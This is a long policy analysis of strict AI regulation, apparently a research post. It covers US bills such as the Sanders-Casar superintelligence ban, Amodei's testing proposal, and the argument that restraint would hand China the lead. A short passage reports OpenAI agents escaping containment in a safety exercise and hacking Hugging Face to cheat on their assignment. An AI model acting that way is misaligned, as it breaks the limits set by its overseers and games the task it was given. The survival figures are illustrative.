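Some attempts failed badly. The Soviet Union signed treaties against biological weapons and went on developing them. About ten countries have nuclear weapons despite decades of effort to stop their spread, though many more could have built them and nobody has tested a larger bomb than the Soviet Union did in 1961. During the Covid pandemic, Russia and China relaxed their rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did. But those vaccines were less effective, which AI Impacts attributes to the West's lead in medical research.

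The pandemic also showed that a government can override its own regulators. The American health agencies hurried once the president wanted a Covid vaccine badly enough, though Lowenstein cited Operation Warp Speed, the programme to produce the vaccines quickly, as proof of how reluctant they were to do so. A government that came to see AI as essential to national power could override an AI regulator in the same way.

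AI Impacts argues that rules prevent invention much more easily than they prevent copying, because a copier already has the design and knows that it works. If so, rules are more likely to prevent superintelligence, which nobody has built, than the copying of models that already exist. AI is also easier to move than a reactor, since people can do the research remotely and send the result anywhere as software. But training a frontier model takes a lot of expensive hardware, and at several stages of the chip supply chain only one company or a few can do the most advanced work.

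A bigger difference is speed, since nuclear rules tightened over years. Amodei points out that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies, and that Congress can take several years to pass a law. If AGI arrives by 2030, an agency that started work next year and slowly accumulated rules would probably be too late. Lowenstein's idea of a growing bureaucracy made more sense in 2022. Someone with the same fears today has more reason to want a rule that takes effect immediately.

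### From disclosure to prohibition

Governments and companies have put forward measures that differ enormously in strength.

| Measure | What it forbids | Status in December 2026 | Likely effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Keeping safety procedures, tests and serious incidents secret | State laws, passed in 2025 | Very small |
| Anthropic's testing proposal | Releasing a model that officials judge too dangerous after outside tests | A company's proposal | Delays releases, with less effect on development |
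| Moratorium on AI data centres | Building new AI data centres | Proposed in Congress in March 2026, not passed | Small at first, growing each year |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, "precursor" systems and, for a time, all advanced development | Introduced in Congress in September 2026, not passed | Would halt frontier development in the US |

A company can obey the disclosure laws and still train whatever it likes. Anthropic supported both laws, and a similar one that Illinois passed in early 2026. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless work while missing the real risks. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety policy, he writes that when a company fixes a list of requirements in advance, those that turn out to matter very little can easily take up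 95% of the effort. Lowenstein would have welcomed the wasted effort if it caused delay. But the reports cause little, because a few employees can write them while everyone else keeps working, and nobody has to wait for a regulator to respond.

Amodei no longer thinks disclosure is enough. His essay proposes treating frontier models like aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before airlines can fly them. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if it judged the risk unacceptable. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

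This includes the power to refuse, which strict regulation requires, but its purpose is to catch dangerous models, not to slow AI down. A safe model would be delayed only by the time the tests took. The power covers only deployment, so a company might keep a blocked model and use it for its own research. That is a serious gap for anyone worried about recursive self-improvement, which would happen inside a laboratory before any release. An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, has a similar gap because its text on Congress.wiki defines deployment as giving others access to a system outside the developer's custody. The bill went to a committee in September 2025, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Amodei accepts that stricter measures may become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

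Limits on compute work earlier in the process. A March 2026 draft bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would impose a moratorium on new AI data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law. The moratorium might affect developers little in the first year, because existing data centres would keep running and researchers would keep finding more efficient methods. The shortage of compute would grow after that. The moratorium would be fairly easy to enforce, because nobody can hide a large construction site for long.

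Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the much stricter Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and released its text on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's announcement referred to a recent incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise. They had hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment.

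The bill would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also immediately pause work on any system whose training takes 10²⁵ or more operations, a threshold that OpenAI's GPT-4 had probably crossed by 2023 (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving the department understaffed, or shorten it to win a race by staffing the department quickly and writing easy rules.

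Another part of the bill would go further still and forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", even if a company uses the system only internally. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first of the six traits, the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others include a system's capacity to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

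*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that some violations of the proposed ban could bring up to 20 years in prison. A few employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it doesn't pass before January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. The campaign group ControlAI has been working with legislators in several countries on similar bans, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

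Some supporters of regulation oppose the bill. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he thinks a pause of several years may be necessary. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, objects to a ban that is permanent and unilateral.

### Whom the rules would slow

One commenter on Lowenstein's post warned of regulatory capture, in which the biggest companies end up controlling the regulator. In the commenter's view, the FDA is so good at obstruction because established drug companies profit from it. An AI agency influenced by the leading laboratories would give their projects official legitimacy and obstruct their competitors.

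Another commenter replied that even a captured agency slows things down, and that an undeserved approval doesn't make a system more dangerous than it already was. Someone else thought capture might help, because a few protected companies would find it easier to agree on safety than many competitors would. But neither reply works if the agency hardly slows the leading companies. Those companies are the most likely to build dangerous AI first, and protection from competition could give them more money to build it.

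The 2025 Senate bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, according to Legisletter. That comes to $365 million a year, which would ruin a start-up but not a company with revenue in the tens of billions of dollars.

Regulatory capture is a greater danger where officials must use judgement, as under Amodei's testing scheme, than under a flat ban on construction. Anthropic wrote a bill to go with the essay and intends to spend heavily on promoting it, so the company is helping to design its own supervision. But the compute threshold would exempt small developers, and a company that wanted rules to keep out competitors would be unlikely to choose that. Amodei also asks for safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

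Other readers worried that strict rules would stop the wrong research. One argued that DeepMind could afford lawyers and compliance staff, while a small nonprofit such as MIRI might find its work illegal as soon as it used a computer. Even if the law exempted alignment research, a court might read the exemption narrowly. Another reader thought this unlikely, since regulators usually step in when a product could harm its users, and MIRI didn't sell products.

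That answer was reasonable in 2022 and still holds for rules about public release, but not for a ban on possession. Researchers who study how AI systems deceive people need a system that does so, and under the wording that Reason reports, having one would be illegal. With the illustrative rates used earlier, rules that halved *d* but cut alignment research by four-fifths would reduce the chance of survival from 9% to about 4%. A threshold based on compute would do less damage, because researchers can run many useful experiments on smaller models. But it would still stop them from training new frontier models to study, so a strict law would need to license some of that work explicitly.

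### Ignorant officials and powerful ones

Regulators often misunderstand what they regulate, and AI is harder to understand than most things. Before Lowenstein's post, another forum member had argued that compliance officers who couldn't tell dangerous AI from harmless AI would permit the dangerous kind. Lowenstein thought such officers would sooner stop all research than allow the dangerous kind.

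Which of them is right depends on what happens when an official can't decide whether a model is safe. Under a licensing law, the company has to wait for approval, so the release is delayed. Under Amodei's proposal, the government can stop a release only if it finds an unacceptable risk, so an undecided official has to let the model through. Grace's claim that obstructing a technology takes little understanding therefore applies to rules that require permission, and much less to rules that require proof of danger.

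One reader of Lowenstein's post feared that the agency might end up in charge of a superintelligence that people could control. The agency would then have enormous power and very little accountability, the reader argued, because voters don't understand AI well enough to check the agency. Another reader answered that regulators can slow things down but have neither the legal power nor the skill to seize an AI system and run it. Lowenstein added that permanent bureaucracies do their harm by withholding useful things from people. Lowenstein would also have preferred a superintelligence controlled by a dictator to one controlled by nobody. People who think endless tyranny could be worse than extinction would not accept that preference.

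During the 2023 debate over an AI pause, some people also feared that a lasting ban would need a worldwide police state, because researchers might move to countries with weaker laws and better algorithms might eventually let someone build AGI on a personal computer. AI Impacts replies that governments have restrained nuclear power and human genetic modification through ordinary institutions, and that algorithms would improve much more slowly once money and talent had left the field. It acknowledges that its precedents mostly cover about fifty years and are much weaker evidence about a ban lasting a thousand. But it doubts that a police state would outlast normal regulation even over that period, since either would need each new generation to believe in it.

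This is convincing for a ban lasting a decade or two, when governments would mainly need to watch large data centres and a few chip companies. It is less convincing for a permanent ban, because if algorithms kept improving even slowly, inspectors would have to check smaller and smaller machines, and eventually those in people's homes.

Scott Alexander has a different worry about permanent bans, which is that humanity may not do well without AI. He estimated a more than 50% chance that, without it, humanity would die out or decline severely within a century, from causes such as engineered diseases and political decay. AI Impacts considers this far too pessimistic and cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 1 in 30 for an existential catastrophe from engineered diseases over the same period. The two estimates cover different outcomes, since Alexander's includes impoverishment and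 stagnation, but Ord's suggests that engineered diseases, the deadliest cause Alexander lists, account for only a small part of the 50%.

### Finding words a court could apply

Campaigners often define the AI they want to ban by its possible result, human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* objects that a law has to work before the harm happens, and nobody would be left to enforce this one after an extinction. The post recommends copying nuclear treaties, which banned concrete steps towards a weapon, and making companies liable for creating a dangerous situation regardless of intent. Courts can tolerate vague wording in ordinary criminal cases because a mistake there doesn't end civilisation, but with AGI the lawyer expects companies to find ways around any imprecise limit.

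In *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, another forum member doubted that the problem of definition rules out a ban. Legislators have dealt with similar problems by choosing a number. Americans who campaigned against "assault weapons" in the early 1990s used the term loosely, but the law Congress passed in 1994 banned magazines that held more than ten rounds or could be readily converted to do so. Magazines made before the law took effect stayed legal.

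The closest equivalent for AI is a limit on training operations, such as the Sanders-Casar bill's limit of 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach that limit in about twelve days at full speed. A developer can therefore tell in advance whether a project will exceed the limit, and inspectors can check using the number of chips and how long they ran. But the operation count measures a project's size, which is only roughly related to its danger. As methods improve, developers can build equally capable systems with fewer operations, so Congress would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would cover more harmless work.

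The bill's other definitions match the danger more closely but are harder to apply. On 3 September, Sanders and Casar proposed in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* to ban systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. According to Stan, the text released later that month covers only systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. This is narrower, but a court would still have to decide which humans and tasks to use for the comparison.

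The list of precursor traits is broader still. It includes deceiving humans, which a poker program does when it bluffs. Reason notes that the sponsors' press release describes today's models as able to hack into computers and automate AI research, both of which are also on the list. By that account, the bill would outlaw the leading laboratories' existing systems. Reason considers this a flaw, but someone who thinks humanity has almost no chance of surviving might consider it the bill's main strength.

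Lowenstein wanted categories to be as vast and ill-defined as possible. That might work for an agency that issues forms and delays permits, but American courts strike down criminal laws that don't give people a fair idea of what they forbid. The Sanders-Casar bill has criminal penalties for reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, so defining its categories that vaguely could lead a court to strike it down.

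Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thinks some Republicans might support. The September bill uses the term once and never defines it, so the drafters of a skinny bill would have to decide how much automation to allow. Developers have already automated a great deal. In November, according to Reason, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

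## What the objection about China claims

Whether Congress passes a full ban or a narrower bill, the law would bind only companies within reach of American courts. Critics of strict regulation therefore ask what Chinese developers would do while those companies were restricted.

In September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, a reporter asked Donald Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or accept regulation. Trump replied that the United States was leading China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He accepted that there might be guardrails, but attributed the warnings about AI to unnamed "negative forces". On the same day Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, called losing the edge to China a "national security threat" (Chen, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering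 over China risk fragmenting global governance*, 2026).

Amodei had made a more careful version of the objection himself in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He wrote that if all the companies in democratic countries stopped or slowed down, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He couldn't see how anyone would persuade them to stop, given AI's economic and military value and the lack of any way to enforce a halt.

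The best-known version of the objection among safety researchers is the first of three concerns that Grace took from Scott Alexander's August 2022 post. Alexander begins by granting that burdensome rules have effectively stopped whole industries, such as genetically modified crops in Europe (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). In Grace's summary, the worry with AI was that people elsewhere would become "the ones whose competence determines whether the world is destroyed", and that their values would determine the future if the world survived.

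Companies and politicians have also used the objection against much milder rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz warning against burdening developers with "European-style regulations", and a 2025 submission in which OpenAI told the government that state AI laws could undermine national security.

These statements combine four claims:

1. Western rules would let China overtake the West in AI.
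2. The dangerous AI would then come from China, so the rules would save nobody.
3. AI led by the Chinese Communist Party would be a catastrophe in itself, even if people kept control of it.
4. China would refuse any agreement to slow down, or would sign one and break it.

The stronger version of the objection rests on the assumptions that American developers are slightly ahead and that AI is about to take over AI research, so a lead of a few months could grow into an overwhelming advantage. If those assumptions are right, a strict American law would give up the lead just when it matters most. If the Chinese system escaped control, everyone would die anyway, and if it obeyed the Communist Party, the party could dominate every other country. A treaty wouldn't help, because neither government could be sure that the other had stopped.

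On this view, the safest course is to stay ahead and use the lead to be careful. Amodei proposes something close to this. He would deny chips and chip-making equipment to autocracies for a few years, which would give democracies time to build powerful AI with more attention to its risks and still finish comfortably first. He also wants a common legal framework for the companies racing within democracies. The strongest version of the objection therefore leaves room for a good deal of regulation, as long as the delay it causes is shorter than the lead.

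### Falling behind

Claim 1 holds only if the rules slow Western developers enough for them to lose their lead. Suppose Chinese developers advance as fast as Western developers would without the rules, and the rules reduce Western speed by a share *s*. A lead of *L* years then lasts *L*/*s* years. If the lead is one year, China would catch up after fifty years if the rules reduced Western speed by 2%, after two years if they halved it, and after one year if they halted Western development completely. The claim is therefore a serious argument against a unilateral moratorium but a very weak one against the state disclosure laws.

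Safety rules could burden AI companies much more than their direct cost implies. Alexander has estimated that the rules under discussion in the United States would add only 1–2% to the cost of training. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* replies that this estimate counts the evaluators' pay but not the delay they cause everyone else. Its example is Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees work in the legal department. That is 2.5% of the staff, but the post argues that they burden the business far more than that. This is plausible, though the post doesn't measure the burden. If the slowdown were 20% instead of 2%, the one-year lead would last five years instead of fifty.

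The objection also assumes that it would matter if China overtook the United States. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that the United States doesn't base its car policy on winning a "car race" against China. Nuclear weapons were different, because a brief monopoly was enough to win a war. Strange Loop Canon describes when AI would be more like nuclear weapons than cars. If AI improves itself rapidly, the race is close, and the rules slow developers down, the result is a disaster. If the United States has a durable advantage, a six-month delay for safety work is probably acceptable. If AI improves gradually, "losing means we're Europe", which the blog regards as unfortunate but bearable. The blog gives little weight to the possibility of AI improving itself without human help.

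One reader of that post doubted that even rapid self-improvement would settle the race. A developer whose system became a million times more capable would still be only a few months ahead, the reader argued, and a rival whose system improved faster could overtake it later. The first developer would win for good only by blocking the others, for example by buying up all the chips. A commenter on the forum post *China won't win the AI race* thought China had a more reasonable chance of winning through AI in factories, though such a win would be less decisive and less permanent than a takeover by superintelligence.

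### The promises behind dropping safeguards

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that the objection fails by its own standard, national security. Abiri calls the policy the objection supports the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it rests on three mistaken assumptions: that a lead gained by speed will last, that regulation slows developers enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first makes a country safer on balance.

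Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index against the first assumption. On a website where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad exam for language models, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. Developers catch up because computing gets cheaper, many companies publish their models, and researchers change jobs and take their knowledge with them.

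These figures are nearly two years old, and exam scores converge anyway as both sides approach full marks. More importantly, a short lead helps the objection in one respect, because rules would use it up sooner. Abiri replies that a lead of a few months isn't worth permanent risks. That is reasonable if AI improves steadily, but it doesn't answer someone who expects self-improvement to make those few months decisive. The evidence does count against Amodei's plan, which requires a lead long enough that some of it can be given up.

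Abiri disputes the second assumption, arguing that good regulation can speed up an industry. Britain's financial regulator let firms test new products under supervision, which cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. The US FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022. Abiri admits that bad rules can be expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

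But the British and FDA examples compare one form of regulation with a slower one, so they don't show that a regulated firm moves faster than an unregulated one. They also apply much better to light regulation than to strict regulation. If Abiri is right that well-designed rules barely slow developers, those rules won't make developers lose the race, but they also won't give alignment researchers more time. Supporters of Lowenstein's plan therefore can't use this part of Abiri's argument.

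Abiri's case against the third assumption is the strongest. Racing without safeguards first spreads tools for cyberattacks and disinformation, then help with biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control. Rivals needn't build dangerous systems themselves if they can steal or copy them. Meta's LLaMA model leaked online in March 2023, and people soon built many others from it. Abiri concludes that countries that race this way end up with "mutually assured deregulation", in which each one's attempt to get ahead makes all of them less safe. This is a good reason for every country to accept safeguards, but a weaker one for a country to accept them alone, since its rivals' systems could still threaten it.

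### Moving the danger to China

Someone whose main fear is extinction should care most about claim 2. The timing model can test it if each side has its own yearly rate of producing dangerous AI, *d*₁ for the West and *d*₂ for China. With alignment arriving at the rate *a*, the chance that it comes first is

survival = *a* / (*a* + *d*₁ + *d*₂)

The rates below are again invented for illustration.

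| Case | *a* | *d*₁ | *d*₂ | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 8% |
| Rules halve the Western rate | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 12.5% |
| Rules remove the Western rate | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 | 33% |
| Rules halve the Western rate, but China's quadruples | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 7% |
| Rules halve both the Western rate and alignment research | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 7% |

In the third row, all the remaining danger comes from China, as the objection predicts, yet humanity's chance of survival has quadrupled. Western restraint helps even if authoritarian countries continue at the same speed, because fewer projects could end in disaster. Claim 2 therefore doesn't follow just from China continuing at the same speed. Restraint backfires only if it raises China's rate by more than it lowers the West's, if it cuts alignment research by a larger proportion than it cuts the total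 danger, or if Chinese AI would be more dangerous than Western AI.

China's rate would have to rise from 0.02 to more than 0.07 if rules halved the Western rate, and sixfold if they removed it altogether. Investors and researchers might move to China, and Strange Loop Canon notes the Communist Party's record of redirecting capital quickly when it sees a strategic opportunity. But the copying that Abiri describes suggests that Chinese developers would slow down if they had fewer Western advances to learn from. People can reasonably disagree about which effect is larger, but Trump, Johnson and Amodei say only that China would continue or catch up, which is a much weaker claim than that its rate would rise this much.

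The effect on alignment research is more seriously disputed. In the model, rules that halve the Western rate do harm if they reduce alignment research by more than about 42%, and a complete Western halt does harm if it reduces that research by more than 83%. These are big cuts, but in 2022 the Astral Codex Ten Podcast described DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the companies a ban would hit hardest, as having two of the largest safety teams. One worry is that researchers need the newest models to study. Abiri replies that they already have full access to models that deceive people and still can't fix them, so what they lack is understanding. This shows that access isn't enough, but researchers might still need it. Abiri's better example is genetic engineering, where scientists paused some experiments in the 1970s, agreed on levels of containment in 1975, and then continued the research for decades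 without a known public health accident.

People also disagree about whether Chinese AI would be more dangerous. The model can't show the difference while it treats every dangerous system as fatal, so let *q*₁ be the chance that a Western system kills everyone if it comes first and *q*₂ the chance that a Chinese one does. Then

survival = ( *a* + *d*₁(1 − *q*₁) + *d*₂(1 − *q*₂) ) / ( *a* + *d*₁ + *d*₂ )

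If *q*₁ is 50% and *q*₂ is 90%, humanity's chance of survival is 48% without rules, 46% if rules halve the Western rate, and 40% if they reduce it to zero, so the objection is right in this case. If Western and Chinese systems are equally dangerous at 50%, the chance of survival is 54% without rules, and it rises to 56% if rules halve the Western rate and to 67% if they reduce it to zero.

The more dangerous Western systems are, the more dangerous Chinese ones must be for unilateral restraint to increase the risk. Someone who gives a Western system a 20% chance of killing everyone should oppose unilateral restraint if they put the Chinese figure above 30%. But for someone who puts the Western figure above two-thirds, restraint helps even if a Chinese system would certainly kill everyone, because alignment would still be solved first a third of the time if the West left the race. This may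 explain much of the disagreement between Amodei and Yudkowsky. Amodei thinks a careful Western company would probably succeed, so he has a lot to lose by letting someone else go first. Yudkowsky thinks almost any builder would fail, so for him it hardly matters which country the builder is from.

The model's weakest assumption is that China's rate is low and constant. At 0.02 a year, China working alone would take fifty years on average to build dangerous AI, which anyone who thinks Chinese developers are right behind will find absurd. With a rate of 0.08, a complete Western halt would raise survival only from 5% to 11%. If China were exactly one year behind and would build dangerous AI on schedule whatever the West did, a Western halt would buy one year, during which alignment would have about a 1% chance of arriving. This most damaging version of claim 2 still doesn't mean that the rules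 save nobody, and Lowenstein valued short delays for their own sake, but a 1% chance is a small benefit from a complete halt.

### A future led by the Communist Party

Claim 3 applies only if somebody has solved alignment, at least well enough for the Communist Party to stay in control of its AI, whereas claim 2 assumes that nobody has. Both fears can be reasonable, but they concern different futures, since a Chinese system that killed everyone could not also rule the world for the party. The lower the odds a person gives humanity of surviving, the less weight claim 3 deserves, because humans rule in few of the futures that person expects.

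Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the groups he fears might use AI to seize power. China is second to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already runs an extensive surveillance state. He imagines the party commanding swarms of autonomous weapons, finding dissenters by reading everyone's communications, and using personalised propaganda and superhuman strategic advice. He writes that a country without comparable AI would face something like a war between humans and mice. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second, since their governments could turn the same tools on their own citizens.

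*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticizes this argument as strange. Amodei himself says that the Chinese people are the most likely victims, and the article argues that a government can be authoritarian at home without threatening other countries, so the right question is whether China is aggressive. The correction is fair, but past restraint may be a poor guide to how any government would behave once it had weapons that nobody could resist.

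Repression inside China is also a weaker argument against Western rules than it appears, because the party doesn't need to be ahead of the United States to watch its own citizens. It would have the technology for that whether or not Congress regulated American companies. Western rules would change the outcome only if they let China gain power over other countries. That would require a large lead that lasted long enough to use, and if Abiri is right that leads disappear within months, a Chinese lead would too.

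Claim 3 is mainly an argument against a unilateral halt or long slowdown. It doesn't count against a mutual pause that preserves the current American lead, and it supports export controls. Whether rule by the Chinese Communist Party would be as bad as extinction is a separate question, and someone can fear both without thinking them equally bad.

### Refusing or cheating

Claim 4 is an objection only to a mutual pause, since the United States can pass a law alone without China's agreement. The claim contains two predictions, one about China refusing a pause and one about China breaking it. China will refuse a pause if its leaders think the benefits of racing outweigh the danger. It can break one successfully only if it can train powerful systems without inspectors noticing in time.

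Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* satirizes people who won't distinguish a unilateral pause from an agreement with China. One speaker proposes a transparent, enforceable agreement, and the other keeps shouting that a unilateral pause would be treason. The first asks whether the real worry is that China would refuse or that it would cheat, and never gets an answer. The dialogue quotes the campaign group PauseAI, which wants a treaty that China also signs, and Yudkowsky, whose stated goal is "not to have your country unilaterally cease AI research and fall behind". Some people sympathetic to a pause had taken the same view in the 2023 debate. One participant in the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire* thought a unilateral halt would lack credibility and probably wouldn't affect the wider race.

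The first speaker says that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause. That may have been true of the leading campaigners, but Lowenstein's 2022 plan didn't depend on China's consent, and neither does the Sanders-Casar bill. Claims 1 to 3 are therefore relevant objections to that bill, but not to PauseAI.

The dialogue's first speaker answers the prediction that China would refuse a pause by arguing that China has more reason than the United States to accept one, because it is losing the race. But a country that is behind might also suspect that a pause would keep it behind. In Chen's report for the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, Xin Qiang of Fudan University says AI governance shouldn't become a tool for locking in existing advantages. Amodei's plan is the kind of arrangement Xin objects to, because it aims to keep the democracies ahead.

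Amodei is sceptical about most international cooperation on AI, but he makes an exception for biological weapons, since "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". The same reasoning should apply to human extinction, which would kill the dictators as well, though the danger of superintelligence is less widely accepted than the danger of plagues. If Chinese leaders came to believe that superintelligence would probably kill them, they would have a selfish reason to stop, with or without a treaty. Grace gives the example of genetically modifying people. This could make a country more competitive, but hardly any country pursues it, even though governments never explicitly coordinated to avoid it. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies there.

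The worry about cheating is harder to dismiss, because a government that believed AI was dangerous might still trust its own scientists to avoid the danger. The dialogue's first speaker thinks inspectors could monitor data centres less intrusively than they monitor nuclear sites. Abiri wants early and verifiable limits, but writes that AGI projects inside commercial data centres would be "extraordinarily difficult" to monitor, and that anyone could copy a finished model. Secretly copying an existing model would matter less to a pause than secretly training a new one, which takes a great many chips in one place or in several connected places.

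## How large the US lead is and what regulation would cost it

The larger the US lead over China in AI, the more regulation the United States can adopt without losing it. Scott Alexander tried to calculate how much in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten. The essay probably dates from November 2025, since it draws on a report from 25 October and the Astral Codex Ten Podcast released a reading of it on 2 December. Some of his numbers now need updating, but the method is still useful.

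### Alexander's calculation

Alexander divides the race into contests over compute, models and applications. Companies use compute to train models, then build the models into applications such as internet search, which could later include factories and weapons. He estimates that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China, and he thinks this gives it a lead of one to two years. A model's quality depends mainly on the compute used to train it, so a lead in compute produces a lead in models. China's best chance is in applications, because it is already better than the United States at advanced manufacturing and at building things like high-speed railways, and its government can override objections about lost jobs or intellectual property.

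He thinks Chinese leaders know this and have chosen a plan that some observers call "fast follow". They expect to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. Until then, Chinese developers smuggle in chips and copy American advances, which keeps their models one or two years behind instead of four or five. Meanwhile, Chinese companies try to use those models in robots, drones and factories before the Americans do.

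The plan makes sense only for leaders who don't expect superintelligence, because otherwise even a year's lag could be disastrous. Strange Loop Canon replies that Chinese leaders could change their minds quickly. Liang Wenfeng, who heads DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI lab, already believes in superintelligence.

Alexander then estimates what safety rules would cost, using disclosure and testing laws such as California's SB 53. Two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, METR and Apollo Research, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year by his estimate, so he supposes a large company would spend $25 million. That is about 0.1% of the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-6, which he expected to be at least $25 billion. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would make the real cost about ten times larger, or 1% of training costs. Outside audits and chips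 that report their location, which safety campaigners want next, might add another 1%.

If training costs 2% more, a country that could train a model ten times as big as its rival's can now train one about 9.8 times as big. Alexander doesn't convert this loss into time, but his other figures make it possible. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, and every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, then raising training costs by a share *c* sets American developers back by

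time lost = (1 to 2 years) × log₁₀(1 + *c*)

| Rise in training costs | Compute advantage left | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9-fold | 2–3 days |
| 2% | 9.8-fold | 3–6 days |
| 10% | 9.1-fold | 2–4 weeks |
| 100% | 5-fold | 4–7 months |
| 900% | None | 1–2 years |

The rules would therefore shorten the US lead by only a few weeks even if Alexander's estimate were off by a factor of five. But the formula accounts only for money, not for delays. A company that waits three months for a permit loses three months however many chips it owns, so the calculation works much better for disclosure laws than for licensing.

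Alexander is more worried about laws that discourage people from using AI. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to assess it every year for discrimination, notify the people affected and let them appeal. He thinks rules like these could frighten small organisations away from AI altogether, which would hurt the United States in applications, where China is strongest. That loss is hard to express in terms of compute.

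### Checking the chip figures

Alexander took several of his numbers from *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The report puts the existing American advantage in AI supercomputing at about fivefold, but Alexander puts it at tenfold. By his own conversion, a fivefold advantage would mean a lead of 8 to 17 months instead of 12 to 24. A 2% rise in training costs would still shorten the lead by only three to six days, so the error hardly affects his conclusion about light regulation.

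The report's larger ratios compare the chips each country would add during 2026, not all the chips it owns. The Institute expected American chip companies to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, Nvidia's best chip. If none went to China, US buyers would get three-quarters, or about 5.17 million. Chinese companies would make the equivalent of about 167,000, so the US would add about 31 times as many as China.

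The Institute assumed that smugglers would take 4% of American production, as they had in 2024. That is about 276,000 chips, more than China's domestic output, and it sharply cuts the US advantage, to less than 12 to 1. Legal sales would cut it further. Nvidia was hoping to sell China the B30A, which has about half the computing power of a B300 at about half the price, so a buyer could match any American data centre by using twice as many chips.

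| What happens to American chips in 2026 | US advantage in compute added that year |
|---|---|
| No sales and no smuggling | 31-fold |
| No sales, smuggling at the 2024 rate | 11.2- to 11.7-fold |
| Cautious sales of the B30A | 3.3- to 4-fold |
| Baseline sales of the B30A | 1.7- to 2.4-fold |
| Heavy sales by all American chip companies | From 1.6-fold to a small Chinese advantage |

Alexander rounds the smuggling figure down to 10 and uses the baseline for legal sales, which he gives as "about 2x" and later as 1.7. This is a fair reading of the report, although the cautious scenario would have made his point less dramatic. By his conversion, a fall from 31-fold to 1.7-fold would shorten the US lead by 15 to 30 months, roughly 150 times the effect of a 2% rise in training costs. The true loss would build up more slowly, because both countries keep their older chips, but the two effects differ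 so much in size that this hardly matters.

He therefore finds it strange that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules also want to sell China chips. His main example is David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who tried to weaken export controls while warning that regulation would make the US lose the AI race.

The Trump administration decided against selling the B30A. But the news site Semafor reported that the Commerce Department would allow exports of an older Nvidia chip, the H200, soon after *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025) had assessed such exports. The H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C, then China's best chip, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that quantity matters most, because a few hundred thousand such chips would affect the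 balance far less than several million. Without any restrictions, China would probably have bought more than two million within a year.

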